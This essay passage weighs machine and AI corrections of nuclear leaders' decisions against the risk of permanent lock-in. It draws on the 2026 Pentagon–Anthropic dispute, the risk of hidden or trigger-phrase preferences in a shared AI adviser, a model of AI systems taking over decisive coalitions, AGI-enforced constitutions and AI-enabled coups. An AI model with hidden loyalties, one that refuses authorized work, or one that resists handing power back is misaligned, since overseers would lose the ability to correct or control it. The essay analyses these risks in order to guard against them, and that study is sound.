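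On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic may have had noble intentions but said that the law concerns what a company does, not why. It found that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized and necessary. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

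That part of the reasoning would apply to almost any developer. The distinction in Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent seems more useful for an AI adviser. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly is not a supply chain risk under that law. A president who knows that an adviser refuses to discuss first strikes can ask somebody else about them, but no president can adjust for a preference that a developer has trained into the model without telling anyone. That would be a secret correction much like Crutchfield's, applied to the advice instead of the water supply.

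On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed this on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). On November 20, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

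Replacing Claude took a long time. In September, more than six months after Trump's order, Michael said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the war against Iran after the talks had collapsed. No president could wait months for a new adviser in a crisis, so even a supplier whose only power is to withdraw could have considerable influence.

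The government also has influence. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Companies that want the work must therefore give up contractual limits of the kind Anthropic kept. If governments bought AI advisers for presidents on the same terms, the only limits on what an adviser helped with would be the law, the model's training and the president's staff, who answer to the president.

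### One adviser for many leaders

According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whoever made it, mainly because that model might fall behind its competitors. If many governments took advice from the same model, the greater danger would be that somebody could influence all of them by changing it once.

Suppose an enemy has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any one adviser. If nine leaders use nine separate advisers, the chance of corrupting all of them is one in a billion. If they share one, it is 10 percent.

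The change could be small enough to escape notice. Suppose 40 governments each use the adviser for 50 important decisions a year, and a slight change in its advice alters one decision in 20. Whoever made the change would alter 100 decisions a year, but only two or three in each government, and each of those might look like an ordinary judgment call. The adviser could encourage one country to stand firm in a border dispute and the other to give way. Both leaders could ignore it, but neither would know what the other had heard. Elections might not end this influence, because a new leader could inherit the same adviser.

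A spy or a disloyal engineer might make such a change, but so might the developer or its home government. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act concerned the American military's use of Claude, but a foreign leader with an American AI adviser could reasonably wonder what else the US government might compel a company to do, and whether the company would be allowed to tell its customers. A leader with a Chinese AI adviser would have the same worry about the Chinese government.

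### Possible checks

Approval by a legislature would give an adviser's limits more legitimacy than a contract between a company and a department. Representatives could argue in public about surveillance or first strikes, and voters could replace them. In the American dispute, these questions went to negotiators and then to judges, who ruled on retaliation and procurement law rather than on which limits Claude should have. But voting on rules wouldn't tell a legislature whether the finished model follows them. In a country where the ruling party obeys the leader, the legislature's approval would add almost no legitimacy.

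Several independent advisers would make corruption harder. Suppose each of three advisers has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt and the leader follows the majority. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.7 percent. If there is also a 3 percent chance that a single cause corrupts all three, such as a secret government order, the total rises to about 3.7 percent, which is not much better than having one adviser.

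The Pentagon now wants multiple models, which protects it if one supplier falls behind or withdraws. But all the suppliers must accept the same clause on lawful use, the issue that divided Anthropic and the department, so they are less independent on that issue. AI advisers to a president would need different owners, different training and, ideally, different people writing their instructions. They would also have to explain their disagreements briefly enough for a president to absorb in a few minutes.

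Publishing the adviser's instructions would let opponents and journalists see whether anyone had told it to put the regime's survival first. It would reveal much less about preferences that came from training. Publication could also help an attacker. If the instructions told the adviser to recommend waiting until ground radar confirmed a launch, an enemy would know to disable the radar. A government could show such details to a legislative committee and publish the rest, but somebody would still have to verify that the adviser in the president's office used those instructions.

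Outside auditors could do that, and could also test the model for hidden preferences. They would have to repeat the work after every update, and they could easily miss a rare fault. If a hidden preference affects one situation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random situations has about a 10 percent chance of including one. With 30,000 situations, the chance is about 95 percent. Even the larger test would probably miss a preference that appeared only when someone used a particular phrase.

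An audit may not create trust either. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance, and had not identified it as a supply chain risk before March 2026. That vetting concerned security, not whose values the model should have, so it could not have settled the later dispute. Auditors appointed by the president would also have a reason not to examine the president's own adviser too closely.

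The remaining check is a right to refuse. Leaders could reject the advice, officers could ask for a second opinion without harming their careers, and developers could decline a contract without the government punishing them for saying why. These rights would do little good unless the staff could still assess a missile warning without the adviser, so they would need to practice without it regularly. Letting leaders reject advice would protect them from a corrupted adviser, but a reckless leader could also use that right to ignore sound advice.

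## Could a correction become permanent, and would that be worse than the risk?

A reckless leader can ignore good advice, but not a correction that nobody has the power to refuse or repeal. In 2016, Persson and Savulescu imagined making part of the God Machine permanent. Killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented would be on the "black list irrevocably", so the machine would always prevent these acts. A permanent white list would contain acts the machine must allow, though they give no examples. An elected assembly could decide only about borderline acts, and the case for preventing one of these would grow if people began to commit it often. The machine would interfere if members were about to change the status of anything on the permanent lists.

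Because the machine works unnoticed, these legislators would not feel overruled. Someone who had planned to propose a repeal would change their mind or forget. After a century of votes upholding the lists, nobody could tell from the record whether the members had ever agreed with the lists.

Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy, but answer that democracy is not infallible, since Hitler came to power by election in 1933. The example is weaker than it looks, because President Hindenburg appointed Hitler, whose party never won a majority in a free election. When the Reichstag voted in March 1933 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding and storm troopers were threatening the rest. That vote did not reclassify murder or torture, so the permanent lists would have allowed it. The machine would have stopped the later murders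 if its designers had counted the victims as innocent, but it would have left a dictator in charge of everything the lists did not cover.

The permanent lists would also settle questions that are still open. Almost any nuclear strike on a city kills innocent people, so a strict reading of the black list would forbid retaliation forever, whatever later generations thought about deterrence. A white list could protect people from the machine, for example by making criticism of the government permanently safe, but a harmless act can become dangerous after it is listed. An assembly in 1950 might well have put publishing scientific results on the list. The list would then have protected scientists in 2005 when they finished publishing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people.

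### Rulers, rules and values

Lock-in occurs when values, rules or holders of power become extremely hard to change for a very long time. One of these can last while the others change. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, although the official ideology has shifted. Every American state has always had two senators, whoever was in office. Values could outlast both rulers and rules. If parents everywhere could make their children indifferent to the suffering of foreigners, that indifference might survive many elections and new constitutions.

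A launch block with an unchangeable list would lock in a rule. Compulsory moral bioenhancement might lock in values, and a drug that made opponents docile could lock in whoever controlled the supply. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the persistence of values matters much more than whether a particular person or regime survives. This seems right for the very long run, but the regime's survival would still matter to the people living under it.

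MacAskill finds the word "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that nobody can leave. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change course but never will. The best definition he knows comes from a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* says that a feature of society is locked in from the moment when uncertainty about its long-run future falls sharply. By this definition, a correction could be locked in even while parliament kept the legal right to repeal it, if it had become clear that no parliament ever would.

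### Corrections that protect themselves

A launch block could end up protecting its own rules even if it didn't read anyone's mind. Engineers would first program it to refuse certain orders. To stop a reckless president from changing the program, they would make it reject software updates that altered which orders it refused. A determined president might send someone to cut the wires, so they would add defenses against tampering. Each step is ordinary good security, but by the end the system would block an elected government that wanted a different rule just as it would block an attacker.

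People corrected with drugs or genetic changes could themselves protect the correction from being reversed. Someone might choose a preference that includes wanting to keep it, such as being loyal to a religious teacher and wanting to stay loyal. MacAskill expects that future technology will let people make such changes precisely, and that social pressure could spread them well beyond extremists. He also thinks a future dictator who could design citizens to support the regime might not need to spy on them at all.

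No existing drug can do that, but a weaker effect might be enough. If the treatment made people somewhat more supportive of the program, more of them would vote to continue it and to treat their children. About eighty years later, hardly anyone alive would remember growing up without it. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and people with better views replace them. If morality advances similarly, treating every child could remove one of the main sources of moral progress.

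If people don't want to undo a change, that doesn't show whether it helped or harmed them. People who have learned to read rarely wish they hadn't, but a treatment that made people content with anything would produce the same result. A better test is whether treated people can still understand the case against the treatment and sometimes agree with it. Drugs have an advantage over genetic changes made before birth, because people could stop taking them for a year and then decide whether to resume.

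### Forgetting how to decide

A correction can also become permanent because people can no longer manage without it. If software checks every missile warning and officers serve for about 25 years, then after about 25 years no serving officer will have judged a warning alone. The government could still switch the software off, but doing so might be more dangerous than leaving it on.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this kind of loss. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. It looks at decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members get their way if they all agree, and especially at minimal ones, which would stop being decisive if they lost any member. For example, a five-member committee that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each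 possible group of three. If AI systems took over two of the seats, only one of the ten would be entirely human. If they took over a third, they could decide everything by themselves, and the humans could no longer decide anything without an AI system's vote.

AI can reduce human influence in two other ways in this model. People may lose their seats, or an AI system without a seat may control which options reach the people who have one. An AI adviser that discards twenty plans and shows the president three has made much of the decision, even though the president chooses freely among the three. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides every question. That coalition could be a human dictator or a group of AI systems.

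In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from every institution would be very costly. The model describes irreversible loss but does not show that it will happen.

Boudreaux suggests watching for warning signs, such as how often people override an AI recommendation. But a drop from, say, 20 to 5 percent could mean either that the advice has improved or that people have stopped checking it. Supervisors could find out which by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many the officers catch.

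*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. It argues that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and a state that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep earners reasonably satisfied. If AI systems do the work instead, these sources of influence weaken. Organizations that keep humans in charge may lose to faster ones that don't, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

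Oil states are a partial test of what happens when a government needs its citizens' work less, because they can live on oil revenue. Several are absolute monarchies. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. This suggests that losing economic leverage is dangerous but not decisive, especially if strong institutions come first. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs human soldiers, police officers and civil servants. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

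Correcting nuclear leaders' decisions would be a very small part of this process. It could still set a precedent, because people who had accepted a machine's judgment about nuclear war might find it hard to object to a machine setting the budget.

### Rules that outlive rulers

Death has ended many attempts to make a system of belief permanent. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth outlawed the Mass. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that past totalitarian regimes ended because foreign armies defeated them or a new leader relaxed control, as Khrushchev did after Stalin.

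Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do almost any mental work a human can, could remove the problem of succession. In Forethought's summary, a dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It then gives the AGI authority over the police and the armed forces, or builds all military and police robots to obey the constitution and block attempts to build robots that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident or attack can destroy them all. As the working copies learn and change, the government reloads the original to check whether they still enforce the same rules. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution.

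Two rivals could do the same with a treaty. If each could verify that all the other's military AI obeyed the treaty, an AGI could enforce a ban on nuclear attacks long after the presidents who signed it had died. That would solve much of the trust problem between nuclear states, but inspectors would need to understand the internal workings of AI systems far better than anyone can now.

The method would preserve mistakes just as faithfully. If the original misread a clause, every copy would misread it too. The copies would also have to apply their makers' rules to weapons and ways of life the makers never imagined, and their answers might be consistent but not sensible. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether several such institutions with conflicting values might fight one another, leaving the outcome open. If so, lock-in would require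 either a single dominant power or defenses so strong that nobody could conquer anyone else. MacAskill discusses both and thinks a dominant power is fairly likely to emerge after AGI.

A government could start this process with technology that secures its power only temporarily. MacAskill imagines rulers who can secure their power for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even with a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, the rulers would have a 35 percent chance of keeping it through the first ten periods. Because each period is twice as long as the one before, those ten would last 10,230 years.

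Someone could take over a correction and use it to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, note that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to help, but that advanced AI could replace these people. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the three researchers worry most about AI systems that are loyal to one leader instead of to institutions, systems with loyalties nobody can detect, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful AI. They think a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the top AI projects.

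A machine that blocks catastrophic orders would give such plotters a system that can overrule military officers, already built for a good reason. They would only have to add resistance to the new government to its list of catastrophic acts. Screening could be just as useful to them. 80,000 Hours warns that better lie detectors could help a regime find and remove anyone who was not a true believer. A test for malevolent leaders might also need only a few changes to become a test of loyalty.

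### Weighing lock-in against catastrophe

Advocates of a strong correction could accept all this and still think the danger of catastrophe is worse. Whether they are right depends on how much safer the correction makes the world, how likely it is to cause lock-in, and how bad each outcome would be.

As an illustration, take a correction that cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. The chance of a century without one rises from 61 percent (0.995¹⁰⁰) to 74 percent (0.997¹⁰⁰). If a catastrophe destroys everything of value and lock-in destroys half of it, the correction is worth adopting only when

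*0.741 × (1 − L ÷ 2) > 0.606*

where *L* is the chance that the correction leads to lock-in. That means *L* must be below about 36 percent.

This limit is fairly generous, but it depends on some extreme assumptions. A nuclear war might kill billions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild within a few centuries. If civilization had a 90 percent chance of recovering fully and a 10 percent chance of never recovering, the war would on average destroy a tenth of the long-run value instead of all of it. The limit would then fall to a tenth of 36 percent, or about 4 percent. The table gives the limit for other combinations and assumes that a catastrophe would also end the lock-in.

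| | Lock-in destroys all value | Lock-in destroys half | Lock-in destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe destroys all value | 18% | 36% | No limit |
| Catastrophe destroys half | 9% | 18% | 91% |
| Catastrophe destroys a tenth | 2% | 4% | 18% |

"No limit" means that the correction would be worth adopting even if lock-in were certain. The same machine could therefore be worth adopting to prevent the release of an engineered pathogen that might kill everyone, but not to prevent a war that civilization would survive. Recovery from a war might be more dangerous than assumed in the table, though, because frightened survivors might accept a dictatorship more readily than people do now, so the war could itself lead to lock-in.

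The table also includes only losses to the long-run future. A war that killed four billion people would be the worst event in human history even if the survivors' descendants flourished. Anyone who cares mostly about people alive today should put the loss from a war far above a tenth, and would accept a greater danger of lock-in to prevent it.

Another civilization might replace ours after human extinction. MacAskill thinks that if other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually, and that otherwise aliens might settle this part of the universe. If those civilizations would be as good as ours, he suggests, preventing human extinction might be worth 75 percent less than it seems. In the example, this would lower the limit from 36 to 9 percent. But MacAskill suspects that most readers would expect the replacements to be worse than a human civilization.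 The people who would die in the catastrophe also may not care whether another civilization later replaces ours.

Lock-in could be worse than extinction. MacAskill fears that a global dictator would be unusually likely to be a sadist or a psychopath, and might torture enemies for entertainment. If that world were permanent, it would have negative value, which a table can't include if the largest loss it lists is "all value". But if the only thing humanity could never change was a rule against striking first with nuclear weapons, it might lose almost nothing.

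The assumed benefit may also be too high. Cutting the yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.3 percent reduces it by 40 percent, but in the earlier invented example, a correction that reached half of the decision-makers reduced risk by only 10 percent. With a 10 percent reduction, the limit falls from 36 percent to about 10 percent. The starting risk of 0.5 percent is also about twice the yearly rate implied by the median nuclear expert's forecast.

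The result also depends on how long a period the comparison covers. If the yearly risks stayed the same for a thousand years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.7 percent without the correction and 5 percent with it. Accepting certain lock-in would then be better than having no correction, because a 5 percent chance of keeping half the value is worth more than a 0.7 percent chance of keeping all of it. But it makes little sense to assume that nothing else will reduce the danger in that time. If better defenses or better relations between states are likely to arrive within a few decades, a correction only has to last until then, and making it permanent adds danger for little benefit.

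Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of lock-in. In an excerpt on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, but it is referring to perpetual totalitarianism, which is harder to achieve than a thousand years of it. A thousand-year tyranny could be either a dystopia that destroys humanity's prospects or a "dark age" that leaves them open once it ends, a distinction 80,000 Hours cites from the philosopher Toby Ord.

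Caplan's number can't simply replace *L* in the formula, because it covers all causes in the world as it is. His reasoning is more relevant. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks fascism and communism both grew from the belief that the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices and total control could overcome. A worldwide program to correct human minds before they destroy civilization would rest on a very similar belief. 80,000 Hours replies that more global cooperation is probably worth some of this risk, but says it isn't sure how to weigh the two.

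### Should any rule be permanent?

Many democracies already forbid their own voters to change certain things. After the Nazi dictatorship, West Germany adopted a constitution in 1949 that bars amendments abolishing democracy or the protection of human dignity. The reason is similar to the one Persson and Savulescu give, that a majority can make a terrible decision in a bad year and regret it later. Such a clause can make change slower and more conspicuous. But judges can still reinterpret it and a later generation can replace the whole constitution, whereas a machine that controlled people's decisions would prevent both.

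The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis is a reason to want more than a written clause. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been harmless or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world is governed very differently. For example, nuclear weapons might have been easy to make from common materials. If any of several million people could destroy a city, punishing them afterward would not save civilization. Bostrom concludes that the world would need policing effective enough to stop nearly every attempt, and for some dangers a global authority that no state could defy.

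Bostrom expects much less from changing people's motives. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the danger from a technology like this by only 5 or 10 percent. It helps only if it brings the number below what it would take to devastate civilization, and nobody knows whether that is one person or a million. He is more hopeful where only a small number of states can cause the disaster, since making even a few of them more peaceful could help a great deal.

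For the policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which software and human officers monitor. The system would cost about $140 a year per person, less than 1 percent of the world's income. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he warns that a bad ideology could capture a world government and end political progress. He describes what a vulnerable world might require, but doesn't claim to know that ours is vulnerable. Still, he doubts that governments could wait until a black ball appeared, since they have had decades to deal with the nuclear danger and have not ended it.

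The main reason to distrust permanent rules is that earlier generations would have made terrible ones. In March 1861, trying to prevent a civil war, the US Congress approved an amendment that would have stopped any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and less than five years later the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery. A machine built to enforce the 1861 text would have blocked the Thirteenth Amendment.

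Persson and Savulescu could reply that their black list contains only acts that almost everyone has always condemned, and that it is hard to imagine a wiser generation wanting to torture innocent people. But most people in the past also condemned murder, and their worst errors were often about whose killing counted as murder. In 1669, the colony of Virginia declared that a master whose slave died while being punished for resistance had not committed a felony. If the designers of a permanent ban on killing the innocent had shared that view, the ban would have made the exception permanent too. Later generations may decide that we are making a similar error about animals, and a permanent white list that included killing them for food would leave those generations unable to stop it.

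The chance that a permanent list contains an error grows with each entry, which is an argument for keeping it very short. If each entry independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, a list of two would be entirely right about 90 percent of the time, and a list of ten about 60 percent of the time.

### Keeping a way back

Expiry dates are the simplest safeguard. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should end after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorize them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Forethought's more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and other countries were more willing to join the United States because the agreements were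 temporary. Rival governments might likewise accept a shared correction with an expiry date, because any that regretted joining would know when it could leave.

Renewal can become a habit, however. In 2001, Congress gave investigators a new power to collect business records, which was due to expire after four years. Congress renewed it repeatedly and finally let it lapse in 2020. An expiry date can therefore work, but a temporary measure can last more than fourteen years beyond its first deadline. If each 20-year term of a correction carried a 5 percent chance of making it permanent, the chance over a century would be 23 percent. At 10 percent per term, it would be 41 percent, above the 36 percent limit in the first example.

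An expiry date works best if the correction stops unless somebody acts to continue it. A drug does this when it runs out, and engineers could build a launch block that needs a new code every few years. But only people the correction has not altered should vote on renewal, or the result will mean little. A public expiry date is also dangerous for a nuclear state, because a rival might act before that state's leader regains the freedom to strike.

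Narrow scope protects against more of the mechanisms. If a machine can only block launch orders, it can't alter voters, and people will still practice nearly every other kind of decision. Even if the machine became permanent, the loss might be small enough to belong in the last column of the table. Keeping the scope narrow would be difficult. Persson and Savulescu would let the assembly add borderline acts that people had started to commit often, so the list of blocked acts could grow. If there were a 2 percent chance of an addition each year and no act was ever removed, the chance of at least one addition within fifty years would be 64 percent. A physical limit would be more reliable than a promise, because a device that connects only to the nuclear command system can't easily be used against striking workers.

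Somebody outside the system should also be able to switch it off. One way is to divide the power among five keyholders, such as a court, the legislature and bodies that the president does not appoint. To see how the rule for using the keys matters, suppose that each keyholder independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing to end the correction when it should end, and a 10 percent chance of agreeing to end it when it should continue.

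| Keys needed | Chance of ending it when they should | Chance of ending it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | More than 99.9% | 41% |
| Any three | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring three keys looks best on these numbers. But a leader who wanted to launch an unjustified attack would first try to gain control of three keyholders, and one who controlled the courts and the legislature might already control three. The keyholders also need a way to turn the machine off that doesn't depend on the machine, because their authority is only formal if it can block the shutdown message.

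An off switch is useless if nobody dares to use it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military operations. They also recommend preserving the expertise and institutions people would need to take over again. For a launch block or an AI adviser, one test would be to switch it off for a week every year while officers handled real warnings without it. If it cuts the yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.3 percent, a week without it would raise that year's risk only to about 0.304 percent. The government would have to choose the week at random and keep it secret, because a rival that knew the date could plan around it.
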